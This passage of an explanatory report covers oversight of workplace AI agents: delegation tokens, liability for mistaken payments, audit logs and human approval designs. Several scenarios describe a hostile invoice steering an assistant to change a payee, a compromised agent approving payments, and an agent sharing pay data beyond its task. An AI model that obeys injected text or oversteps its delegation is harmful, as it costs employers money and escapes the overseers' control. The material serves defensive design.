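The nesting preserves the history of the handovers, but the standard forbids the receiving system to use earlier actors in its access decisions. If the employer had stopped trusting `invoice-assistant-07`, the accounting system could not refuse the reader for that reason. The sign-in service would have to refuse when it issued the token. The standard also allows narrowing but does not require it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain across successive exchanges. The June draft proposes six ways to do so, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.

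Authority is harder to withdraw once the assistant has passed it on. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event, so cancelling the assistant's token does not automatically cancel the one the reader received. Some newer token formats, such as *macaroons* and *biscuits*, are faster but make withdrawal harder still. An agent can add restrictions to one of these tokens and pass it on without contacting the issuer, so the issuer has no immediate way to cancel it.

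South suggests limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential. If November has 40 invoices, the employer can issue a token that allows 40 payment drafts. If the agent misbehaves, it can then produce at most 40 bad drafts, even if nobody stops it in time.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026), researchers at Huawei, move more of the decision to the moment of use. They model delegation on contract law, in which one party passes a duty to another on stated terms. The authorisation system keeps a graph of who has delegated what to whom, and checks each request against the current graph. A delegation might expire after ten seconds or apply only inside the company's network. If the clerk's delegation to the assistant ends, the reader loses the authority that came through it. Ibrahim and Li prove that their additions preserve a company's existing access rules, and they measure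 the extra computing time on large synthetic examples. But the method protects only systems that consult the graph, and a supplier has no reason to make its portal do so.

Every method here is limited by which agents the organisation governs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish agents that one organisation governs from agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and from those that meet on the open internet. An organisation can act on the whole system by itself only if it governs every agent. If the supplier's agent answers the clerk's assistant, the employer can cut off the assistant but cannot control what the supplier's agent does with the messages it has received.

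### The confused deputy

The term *confused deputy* comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. A company ran a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to separate the permissions it held for its own work from those it should use when acting for a user.

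Hardy's remedy was for the user to supply the permission along with the file name, so that the compiler could write only where that user could. A token that names the requester works similarly for the healthcare agent. If the colleague without access to patients' records makes the request, the token names that colleague as the subject, and the record system can refuse it.

Naming the requester does not help with the hostile invoice, because the assistant itself makes the request with a genuine token. The token has no field to show that a stranger's text influenced the choice of payee, so designs such as CaMeL and FIDES track where data came from.

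An employer that cannot use those designs can limit the damage by removing permissions. Enterprise Security Tech reports that joint guidance from six national cyber agencies considers a scenario in which a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments while appearing legitimate in the audit logs.

### Who bears the loss?

No court appears to have decided a case in which an office AI assistant paid the wrong supplier. The closest legal authorities concern human agents, mistaken payments and hacked email. Under most of them, the employer bears the loss unless it can recover the money.

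The law of agency requires two persons, so the assistant is an agent only in the everyday sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of US law that courts often follow, states that a computer program cannot be an agent and treats it as an instrument of the person who uses it, such as a clerk acting as the employer's agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, confirms that what it calls "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. An order that the assistant sends with the company's credentials will therefore usually count as the company's order.

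Organisations have so far had little success blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had relied on a chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$800. The case was a small claim about a chatbot's statement, and other courts need not follow the decision. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that used AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

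Under Article 88 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank has executed a payment order correctly if it pays the account number on the order, even if the customer entered the wrong number. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn of a mismatch. This check would not catch the clerk's error, because the wrong supplier's name and number match. It might catch a fraudster's account number, if a person sees the warning and the assistant doesn't click past it.

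If a supplier receives money by mistake, the employer can usually demand it back. In *Kelly v Solari* (1841), an English court held that an insurer could recover money it had paid by mistake on a lapsed policy, even if the insurer had been careless. The claim is weaker if the recipient has spent the money in good faith or was owed money anyway. Citibank faced the second problem in 2020, when it meant to pay Revlon's lenders about $8 million in interest and sent them nearly $900 million. A trial court let some lenders keep the money because Revlon owed it to them. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2022, partly because the size of the payment should have made the lenders suspicious.

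If a hostile email had changed the bank details, the money would probably be gone, and the employer might still owe the real supplier. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck* (2015), a federal court in Florida made a buyer bear the loss after it followed a hacker's payment instructions, because the buyer could have phoned to check. A company whose assistant accepts new bank details from an email would be in much the same position.

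The employer could in theory sue the clerk. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court held that an employee who carelessly causes a loss can be liable to the employer for it. Employers rarely use this right. German courts limit it according to how careless the employee was. The employee pays nothing for slight negligence, shares the loss for ordinary negligence and usually bears all of it for gross negligence. Under either approach, a clerk who used the assistant as instructed would have a good defence, though ignoring a warning about the payee would weaken it.

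Employers are also liable for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work. Suppose the assistant tells a supplier that the warehouse supervisor is on medical leave. If the clerk was careless, the employer can be liable for that carelessness. If the clerk did nothing wrong, this rule does not apply, because software cannot commit a legal wrong. The supervisor would then have to base a claim on the employer's own fault, such as giving the assistant the staff directory, or on a statute. Article 82 of the GDPR makes an organisation liable for damage from unlawful data handling unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way.

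**The vendor.** Contracts for business software commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees that the customer paid in the previous year. For a firm with ten licences at €30 a month, the limit would be:

10 × €30 × 12 = €3,600

That is less than this one payment, and the firm would first have to show that the vendor had broken the contract. A vendor that warned customers against using the product for financial accounts will point to the warning. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a vendor's standard terms, though not in every cross-border contract.

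The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company cannot use it to recover a mistaken payment. Outsiders may have more success against vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to argue that a vendor whose software screened candidates was the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law. This early ruling decided only that the claim could proceed, and the alleged agent was the vendor rather than its software.

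An employer therefore has the best chance of shifting the loss if, before signing the contract, it negotiates a higher liability limit for unauthorised payments or buys insurance that covers them.

### What official frameworks ask of the employer

The official frameworks of 2026 say less about who pays than about who should be in charge. IMDA's, published in May and updated in June, is the most specific, though it is voluntary guidance and does not settle legal liability. It holds the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. It recommends that each agent have:

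- a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically
- a link to a supervising agent, a human user or a department that is accountable for it
- a record of whether it is acting independently or for a particular person
- an entry in a central register, along with its permissions

IMDA also suggests that senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach, that product teams test and monitor them, and that security teams set the minimum safeguards. It considers an outside vendor's agent an added risk because the deploying organisation may know little about how it works.

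NIST has mostly asked questions. Booth and colleagues' February paper proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and asked how to link an agent's identity to a human's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. By mid-November, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), summarised the comments and was still inviting more. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the page's new term for AI.) The August blog post takes the firmer position that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of whoever operates them, but none of this is a requirement yet.

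On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published joint guidance on securing AI agents with another US agency and counterparts from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance lists accountability gaps among the risks. It is meant for organisations that deploy and operate agents as well as those that build them, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). Enterprise Security Tech reports that it recommends giving every agent a distinct identity and tightly limited permissions.

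All three favour giving an agent its own identity. An assistant working in the clerk's browser session can have its own identity in the employer's register, with a named person responsible for it, but not on the sites it visits.

### Why named owners are hard to keep

Elsayed and Jones combined a survey of 370 executives with interviews of ten AI governance practitioners and experts from enterprises that were expanding their use of agents. The practitioners described companies where staff without technical training had built thousands of agents with simple tools, faster than anyone could keep track of them. Some feared that an agent would keep giving itself tasks with no clear owner to shut it off.

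Nearly all of them wanted to begin with an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said. In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails the same way.

The evidence shows what worries these people better than how common the problem is, because ten interviews cannot establish how many agents lack an owner, and the survey figures concern what executives want. Elsayed and Jones also work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank the company's experts for their insights, so some interviewees may have been colleagues. But the mechanism they describe is plausible. An employee can create an agent in minutes, it runs with that employee's permissions,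 and no manager is required to accept responsibility for it. When the employee changes jobs, the agent may keep running for a team that doesn't know who built it.

Linking each agent to one person is only a start, because people leave. IMDA's option of linking it to a department lasts longer, but leaves no named person to contact when a payment goes wrong. South recommends planning how ownership will be transferred, so that managing an agent does not depend on one user. For the invoice task, the finance manager could own the assistant while the clerk uses it. If the clerk resigned, the clerk's delegation would end, and the manager would decide whether the monthly payments should continue and in whose name.

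## What do the logs record, and can they show who did what?

Suppose that at 10:04 on 1 December a supplier's balance in the ledger changed from 4,130 to 4,310. The accounting system's log records the change under a clerk's name, but the clerk was in a meeting at the time and thinks the assistant made it. The finance manager wants to know whether the assistant did make the change, what it had read beforehand and whether anyone had agreed to the change.

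### What an investigator needs

An investigator would look for seven things: the clerk's request, the content the assistant read, the action it took, the resource it changed, the identity it used, any approval, and the outcome. The accounting system's log and the browser history each hold part of this. Three other records may hold more:

- A *compliance export* is the vendor's copy of what employees and the assistant wrote, which the customer can retrieve for audits and legal disputes.
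- *OpenTelemetry* is an open standard through which software streams records of its own activity to a system the customer runs, such as a SIEM.
- *Device monitoring* is security software that watches the programs, files and network connections on a laptop.

This is what each record would typically contain if the clerk had used Claude on a company laptop, under Anthropic's Enterprise plan:

| | Accounting system's log | Browser history | Compliance export | OpenTelemetry stream | Device monitoring |
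|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No | No | The full prompt | Only with content capture on | No |
| Content read | Sometimes, which records someone opened | Page addresses | Text, but no images | File paths, with content capture on | Which files a program opened |
| Action | The saved change | Page visits | Calls to tools | Tool names, with details if content capture is on | Programs run, files written |
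| Resource | The ledger entry | The page | Whatever the tool call names | File paths and tool details, with content capture on | Files and network addresses |
| Identity | The clerk | The browser profile | The clerk's Claude account | The clerk's email address and session | The laptop and its user |
| Approval | Only approvals given in the accounting system | No | No separate record | Yes | No |
| Outcome | The new value | No | The text the tool returned | Success or failure | Whether a file changed |

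The compliance export is the most complete of these records. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, it contains the clerk's prompts, Claude's replies, each call Claude made to a tool and the text each call returned. Anthropic builds the transcript from requests that reach its own servers, so it does not depend on the history stored on the laptop. It also therefore shows what Claude returned, "not what occurred on the device".

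The transcript omits images, which is a serious gap when an assistant works by looking at a screen. If Claude read the supplier's statement from a screenshot, the investigator would find only a placeholder. The transcript might show Claude entering 4,310, but the investigator could not check whether that figure matched the screenshot. The transcript also omits the model's reasoning and, by default, cuts off each tool's input and output after 10,000 bytes.

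The OpenTelemetry stream has the best record of approvals. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a June 2026 reference for Cowork, it marks each decision about a tool as accepted or rejected and records the source, which might be a setting or a permanent or temporary permission from the user. If the ledger change ran under a permanent permission, nobody looked at that particular change. Newer versions of the app also record whether Anthropic's classifier approved or blocked a call when it made the decision instead of a person.

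Every event in the stream has an identifier for the prompt that caused it, so an investigator can follow one request through all the tool calls it set off. But by default the stream carries only metadata. It would show that Claude used a tool at 10:04 and that the call succeeded, but not the entry or the amount. An administrator can turn on *content capture* for Cowork sessions started from the desktop app, but sessions started on the web or a phone still send only metadata, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

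Device monitoring can reveal activity that the assistant's own records omit. But an ordinary security sensor on the laptop may detect little of what runs inside the virtual machine used by Anthropic's Cowork. Anthropic is testing a way for employers to run their own sensor inside the virtual machine, though it does not cover cloud sessions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, which concerns the company's programming agent, describes using device monitoring to flag suspicious activity and the agent's logs to help explain it.

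### Six events and two possible stories

The investigator now has to connect these records. Anthropic's transcripts and event stream both include the clerk's Claude account, so they are fairly easy to match. The accounting system has no record of that account or the prompt, so the investigator has to match its log to the others by the clerk's name and the time. This may work if the assistant was doing only one job, but if it was doing two at once, even complete logs may not show which job an action belonged to.

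Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove this with an example in which a user gives one agent two overlapping tasks. The agent's actions in Google Drive, Slack and Confluence, a company wiki, appear in the logs in this order:

| Event | What the log shows | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Read file r₁ in Drive | A |
| e₂ | Read message r₂ in Slack | B |
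| e₃ | Read file r₃ in Drive | A |
| e₄ | Read page r₄ in Confluence | B |
| e₅ | Posted message r₅ in Slack | B |
| e₆ | Wrote file r₆ in Drive | A |

A *trace* is a label that monitoring software gives to a chain of calls in which one call leads to the next. It records cause and effect, and an agent can start several chains for one task or serve two tasks within one chain. The traces therefore do not settle which task each event belonged to. Here are two ways to divide the events:

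| | First delegation | Second delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | e₁, e₃, e₆ | e₂, e₄, e₅ |
| Division 2 | e₁, e₂, e₅ | e₃, e₄, e₆ |

Division 1 groups events by trace. Division 2 is one that Mishra and Sharad's proof allows. Their own second division groups events by tool, but it is the same as Division 1 because all the Drive events are in trace A.

Suppose r₁ is the payroll file. The log is identical in both divisions, but in division 1 the task that posted in Slack never opened the file. In division 2, the same task read the file before posting, so the employer has to find out whether the message included anyone's pay.

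To state the general result, let E be the set of events, C the record of which event led to which, and *a* the details of each event, such as the user, action, resource and time. Let D be the set of delegations, and R ⊆ D × E the true assignment of events to delegations. Ordinary logging keeps the first three and loses R:

F(E, C, a, D, R) = (E, C, a)

The proposition is that if the details in *a* do not encode the delegation, there are two different assignments, R ≠ R′, that produce the same log:

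F(E, C, a, D, R) = F(E, C, a, D, R′)

Nobody can tell from such a log alone which delegation each event belongs to. The proof takes any two different ways of dividing the events between two delegations. The log does not depend on the division, so it is the same for both. With six events and two delegations that each have at least one event, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 possible divisions, all consistent with the log.

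The proof is short because it assumes that no field identifies the delegation, and it follows almost directly that the log cannot reveal it. But the result does show that collecting more of the same data, such as more exact times or more complete traces, would not help. An investigator could still judge one division more likely than another, for instance if the Slack message quoted a figure that appears only in the payroll file.

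The assumption also fails wherever a log includes a suitable identifier. Cowork's prompt identifier partly serves this purpose within its own stream, but it does not reach the accounting system, and one delegation may take several prompts. Mishra and Sharad object to session numbers for similar reasons: retries and helper agents can create several sessions for one delegation, and a plain number does not show which agent passed work to which. A token that names both the clerk and the assistant identifies the task only if the employer issues a separate token for each task.

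### Attaching the delegation when the action happens

Mishra and Sharad conclude that software must record the delegation at the time of each action. They set four requirements for a log that can reconstruct a task:

- **A lasting identifier.** Every event carries the identifier of the delegation it belongs to.
- **Authority separate from cause.** The log records delegations independently of traces, since the two can cut across each other.
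- **A family tree.** When an agent hands work to another, the log links the new delegation to its parent, so that one search finds the actions of both.
- **A shared vocabulary.** Every service's actions translate into the same few verbs, at minimum *read*, *write*, *share* and *invoke*, with consistent descriptions of the resources.

By their assessment, ordinary audit logs meet none of the first three and only part of the fourth.

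The proposed solution is a *gateway*, software that sits between the assistant and its tools. When the clerk starts the invoice task, the gateway creates a delegation identifier and ties it to the clerk's verified account. When the assistant calls the accounting system, the gateway intercepts the call, attaches the identifier, translates the operation into one of the shared verbs and writes a record. A simplified record of the disputed change might look like this:

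```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:04:12Z",
  "delegation_id": "del_november_invoices",
  "delegation_parent_id": null,
  "principal": { "user_id": "clerk" },
  "agent": { "agent_id": "invoice-assistant" },
  "tool": { "name": "ledger", "operation": "entries.update" },
  "action": { "semantic": "write", "outcome": "success" },
  "resource": { "type": "entry", "id": "supplier_0217" }
}
```

The investigator could then find everything the invoice task touched by searching for `del_november_invoices`. The gateway creates or checks the identifier itself, because a compromised agent could otherwise label its actions as part of somebody else's task. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks the record as unbound, so that it can be told apart from a record with missing information.

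The identifier also makes it easier to notice when a task has gone beyond what the user asked for. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales figures and searches the customer database, then opens a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a broad Slack channel. These may look like four ordinary events in separate logs, but when one identifier links them, software can flag that the task has reached a new kind of data and shared something, although nobody had given it more authority.

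The method works better for connectors than for browsers, because a click on a screen has no operation name for the gateway to translate. If the assistant had changed the ledger through the clerk's browser, a gateway might have recorded only a click on the accounting system's site.

### What the experiments measured

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. The agents did three kinds of work: reading from several tools at once, tasks that agents split among themselves, and tasks with many failed attempts. The researchers then tried to reconstruct each task without its delegation identifier, using traces, time windows of five seconds to two minutes, or a combination of clues.

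Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a task's events in the parallel work and 4% in the work with failed attempts. A typical parallel task was scattered over 35 disconnected chains, and a typical task with failed attempts over 55. The median was 100% for tasks that agents split among themselves, but only because the simulation happened to produce one connected trace per task.

Time windows did much better, recovering a median of 100% of events in all three kinds of work. For the worst 5% of tasks, however, they recovered at most 79% of events in the parallel work and 68% in the work with failed attempts. The paper's results table lists 100% for the combined method even at the 5th percentile, but the text attributes the 79% figure to this method.

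These recovery rates may overstate how well the simpler methods work. A method that put the whole day's log into one group would recover every event of the invoice task, along with everybody else's work. Mishra and Sharad do not report how many unrelated events each method included, but they do report how many groupings were consistent with the log. For the combined method, the median number of such groupings ranged from 1,107 to 107,718, depending on the kind of work.

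The gateway reconstructs every task it covers perfectly "by construction", because it writes the answer into the log. The experiments therefore show how badly the alternatives can do on simulated work, but do not test whether a gateway would perform as well in a real office. In a small trial with about 70,000 events, the gateway increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes and added at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect both increases to be larger in full-scale use. They work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for analysing logs and could benefit if organisations adopted such records.

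Even a perfect gateway would not record enough to answer all of the finance manager's questions. It records no prompts or content, so its log would show that the supplier's entry was changed, but not that 4,130 became 4,310. The log also cannot show whether the clerk intended the change. It would list the change under the clerk's delegation even if a malicious instruction in an invoice had caused it.

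The gateway does not record activity that bypasses it, such as work on a personal phone. An employee could also try to hide a leak by using ten small delegations to read ten documents and an eleventh to share them. These would look like separate, modest tasks in a search by delegation, but searching by employee would still show them together.

### How much the vendors record

None of the four vendors sells this gateway as a standard part of its assistant, so for now employers depend largely on what each vendor chooses to log. Anthropic's coverage changed considerably during 2026. In February, Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* explained why the university had disabled the product for everyone. The university's most critical concern was that Anthropic left Cowork out of its audit logs, its data exports and the *Compliance API*, which customers use to retrieve records. Anthropic advised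 customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

In spring, Anthropic expanded Cowork's event stream to include connector calls, files that Claude read or changed, and whether a person had approved each action (Anthropic, *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*). It later added Cowork transcripts to the Compliance API, first in beta (Anthropic, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*) and then, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, in general availability on 26 August. By November, the transcripts also covered Claude's Chrome extension and its add-ins for Microsoft and Google office software.

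Harmonic Security, which sells security software for AI tools, says Anthropic's separate audit log export still contains no Cowork events. In November, Anthropic still warned that the OpenTelemetry stream "doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes". This matters most to employers on the cheaper Team plan, who can get the stream but not the transcripts, because the Compliance API requires an Enterprise plan.

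In July 2026, weeks before the Atlas browser was due to stop working, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* still stated that the browser produced no compliance logs and did not send data to a SIEM. Employees could also clear their own browsing data. If an employer had let staff use Atlas's agent on its accounting system, it would have had little to investigate with apart from that system's own log.

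It is less clear what the logs record for the ChatGPT desktop app that replaced Atlas. According to a late-November version of OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, Enterprise and Edu customers can get logs of conversations, sign-ins, administrators' changes and apps. The *ChatGPT Enterprise connector documentation* from Cyberhaven, a security vendor, also lists tool calls among the records Cyberhaven can collect. But OpenAI's page does not specify whether the logs include each click the assistant makes in Chrome or in another desktop program.

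Some evidence may also be stored only on the employee's machine. Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation from July that conversations in the desktop app's Work mode, which handles longer tasks, "remain on that computer". So an investigator might need the clerk's laptop as well as the compliance logs.

Microsoft's record of Copilot comes closest to covering the investigator's list. According to Microsoft's documentation from February 2026, Purview's audit log lists each file, email or other item that Copilot used, with its sensitivity label and whether Copilot read, created or changed it. The log also shows whether the action succeeded, whether a policy blocked it, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in that item. The prompt and reply appear only as message numbers, so the investigator has to get the text from another record. Microsoft lists no common field for a person's approval.

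Purview can also collect records from other vendors, which helps an employer whose staff use several assistants. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists Purview among the products that can import Claude's activity and chats, and OpenAI lists it as a partner for ChatGPT Enterprise. Keeping the records in one place saves searching, but they will still lack anything a vendor did not log.

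With Gemini in Chrome, marks in the browsing history could show that Gemini opened the accounting system, but not what it typed there. Employees can also normally clear their history, unless an administrator has prevented it. Before allowing auto browse on an accounting system, an employer should ask Google to show what the employer's own administrators would see after one completed task.

### How long the evidence lasts

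An error from 1 December may not come to light until an auditor reads the accounts months later. Vendors keep their records for very different periods:

| Record | How long the vendor keeps it |
|---|---|
| Claude sessions on an employee's computer | Six years, or the organisation's own retention period for chats |
| Cowork sessions in the cloud | No default limit, but the transcript is lost if someone deletes the session |
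| Claude's work in Slack | No default limit, but the transcript is lost if someone deletes the channel |
| OpenAI's compliance logs | 30 days |
| Purview's logs of other companies' AI apps | 180 days, for a charge based on the number of records |

With ChatGPT, the employer would have to download the logs every few weeks, or none would be left for the auditor. With Claude, whether a record survives deletion depends on which product the clerk used. If the clerk deletes a conversation in one of Claude's Office add-ins, the compliance copy remains until its retention period ends. If someone deletes a Cowork session in the cloud, the Compliance API can no longer return it. An employer that expects a dispute should export the transcript before anyone can delete the session.

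The six-year copy of a local session is separate from the history on the laptop, which the company may lose if it wipes the machine. The copy exists only if the employer had the Compliance API turned on when the session took place. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, advises turning it on before employees get access, because nobody can recover the missing records afterwards. Lengthening a retention period also will not bring back transcripts that have already expired.

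Keeping everything for six years also has drawbacks. Anthropic does not mask passwords or personal details in the transcripts, so the transcripts need at least as much protection as the mailbox the assistant read. They also contain a good deal of information about employees. The law firm Redgrave has pointed out that, in a lawsuit, logs showing that Copilot opened certain files could lead the other side to demand those files.

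### Testing the logs and reading them

Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports that in August 2025 Microsoft corrected a fault that had left file references out of some Copilot audit records. When a log has no entry, the assistant may have done nothing or the logging may have failed, and the log alone won't show which. Employers therefore have to test their logging before they need the records.

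A customer's own settings can also cause logging to fail. An employer's server can receive events from Cowork sessions in the cloud only if it has a public web address that meets several conditions. Anthropic's settings page will save an address that does not meet them, and the cloud sessions then send nothing. Sessions on laptops may still send events to the same address, so an administrator who sees those events could easily think that all sessions are being logged.

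New activity takes a few minutes to appear in the Compliance API, so a nightly export that requests only sessions active since its previous run can permanently miss one that Anthropic had not finished processing. Anthropic recommends making each search overlap the previous one by a few minutes and removing the duplicates.

A useful test resembles the clerk's real work. A tester could put an invoice with an unusual name in the shared folder, ask the assistant to read it and update a dummy supplier's balance, then refuse a second change that the assistant proposes. The tester would then check the logs for all seven items on the investigator's list, including the refusal. The test is worth repeating after major updates, and also in the browser, in the desktop app and as a scheduled task, because the same vendor may log these differently.

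Recording an action is also different from reviewing it. Anthropic's lesson for administrators warns that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control" and recommends sending the logs to a security team that already reviews others, with a named person responsible. The volume makes this difficult. If 500 employees each give an assistant ten tasks a day, and each task takes 40 tool calls, the employer collects 200,000 tool events every day:

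500 × 10 × 40 = 200,000

Software has to do most of the sorting. It can raise an alert when an assistant changes a supplier's bank details or sends data outside the company for the first time. OpenAI uses an AI agent to help sort security alerts alongside its Codex logs. If an employer gives an AI reviewer full transcripts, they can contain the same hostile text the first assistant read, which could mislead the reviewer too.

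Alerts are also unlikely to catch the ledger change. The assistant had permission to update the balance, the call succeeded and the amount was plausible, so a security analyst would have no reason to question it. Someone in finance who compared a few of the assistant's entries with the suppliers' statements each month would be more likely to find the mistake.

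## When should a person approve an action, and do approvals work?

A monthly comparison with suppliers' statements finds a wrong balance only after the assistant has entered it. An employer can also require the assistant to get a person's approval before it acts. This helps only if the approver would notice a mistake, and recent studies give reason to doubt that they would.

### Four ways to ask

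The clerk could approve every action. With 40 invoices, that means at least 40 requests, most of them about correct entries. Approving a plan once, at the start, is much quicker and lets the clerk see when the assistant has misunderstood the job. However, the assistant writes the plan before it opens the invoices, so the plan can include "update the supplier balances" but not the figure 4,310 or the new account number on one of the invoices.

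An employer can instead require approval only for consequential actions, such as payments, and let the rest run. Or it can use an automated checker, a model that examines each action and then runs it, blocks it or asks a person to approve it.

Any of these can loosen over time if the product has an "always allow" button, which turns one approval into a standing permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that the button reduces fatigue but quietly widens what the agent may do.

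Timing also matters, because a mistake that nobody catches until the end can mean redoing most of the task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time spent checking, finding and correcting errors, and redoing work. They then had 48 people supervise agents and repair the agents' mistakes. People finished 13.5% sooner with checks during the task than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred checking during the task. For the invoices, a good time to check would be after the assistant has read the totals and before it changes the ledger.

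### What Chrome and Claude do

Chrome's auto browse combines a plan with requests for approval at consequential steps. Besides the messages and forms already mentioned, Google says Gemini "aims to" ask before actions such as changing the user's data, scheduling events and opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. Updating the ledger changes data, so Gemini could ask the clerk to approve every balance.

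Some of these approval requests are more dependable than others. Chrome checks sensitive sites against a fixed list, so the result is the same every time. Before a payment or a message, however, "the agent will try to pause", according to Google's description, quoted by 9to5Google. Berschadski goes further, telling employers that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action, such as finalising a contract or sending a mass email. But on its help page, Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and it makes the user responsible for the result.

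Anthropic lets the employee choose how often Claude asks. In "Manually approve" (Manual), Claude waits for the employee's agreement. In "Automatically approve" (Auto), an automated check reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe, and in "Skip all approvals" (Skip) there is no such check. Each connector tool also has a permission of its own. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* sets out how the two combine:

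| Tool's permission | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without the automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks | Runs, unless the check flags the action as risky | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

In Auto, a tool set to "Always allow" gets less scrutiny than one set to "Needs approval". The "Always ask" permission would suit a tool that sends email, but Anthropic was still introducing it in November 2026, and an organisation's settings may hide it from employees.

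In November, Anthropic made Auto available on Team and Enterprise plans unless an owner (Anthropic's term for a senior administrator) turned it off. Employees could switch modes within any session. New tasks on Enterprise plans started in Manual, except in the Chrome side panel, where they started in Auto. On Team plans, Anthropic was making Auto the default everywhere. An owner can stop new tasks from starting in Auto, but employees who have already picked a mode keep it. To keep the clerk out of Auto, the owner has to turn it off altogether.

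The default is stricter for connector tools that can write. Unless an owner changes the setting, employees must approve such a tool for each task and cannot give it standing permission. One approval might still cover all 40 ledger changes. Anthropic also doesn't explain how this setting works with Auto, in which a tool that needs approval can run without an approval request. An owner should test the combination on a dummy record before relying on it.

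The August version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* forbids Claude to make financial transactions, create accounts or permanently delete anything in the browser, in any mode. According to the guide, only the older side panel shows a plan for approval. In the newer panel, Claude may ask a question or two before it starts work.

### Sorting actions by consequence

An employer that wants fewer requests needs a rule for choosing them. Four questions cover most office work:

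- Can the company undo the action?
- Does it reach anyone outside the company?
- Does it move money, or change where money will go?
- Does it show sensitive information to someone who did not have it?

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests that software should first block whatever the employer forbids, then let low-risk actions run, and send everything else to a person for approval. Actions that nobody thought to classify would therefore also need approval.

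For the invoice task, the answers might look like this:

| Step | Can the company undo it? | Reach outside | Money | Sensitive content | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and read the invoices | Nothing changes | None | None | The mailbox holds private messages | Run, in the invoice folder only |
| Fetch the statements | Nothing changes | The suppliers' portals | None | Account details | Run, on the two portals only |
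| Correct a balance | Yes, if the ledger keeps the old value | None | Indirect | Little | Run for small changes, ask above a set amount |
| Email a supplier about a discrepancy | No | Yes | None | Possibly ledger entries | The clerk approves |
| Post the summary in the team chat | Only until someone reads it | None | None | Possibly personal details | The clerk approves |
| Draft the payments | Yes | None | None yet | Account numbers | Run |
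| Release the payments | Not reliably | Yes | Yes | Account numbers | A second person approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Only before the next payment | None at first | Redirects it | Account numbers | Forbidden to the assistant |

A wrong balance can be corrected only if somebody notices it. If the assistant misread the supplier's statement, the ledger and the draft payment will both show the same wrong figure, 4,310, and an approver who compares them will see no problem. Whoever releases the payment therefore needs to see the statement as well.

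Software can do some of the work of sorting actions by their consequences, but not reliably. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model label 120 connector tools by their consequences, using each tool's name, description and input format. When Yan simulated rules that forbade a whole category of action, rules based on these labels missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the rest. The model also labelled each tool only once, without looking at individual requests. If one ledger tool can change both a balance and a bank account number, the rule has to depend on which field the assistant is changing.

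### Do people notice a bad action?

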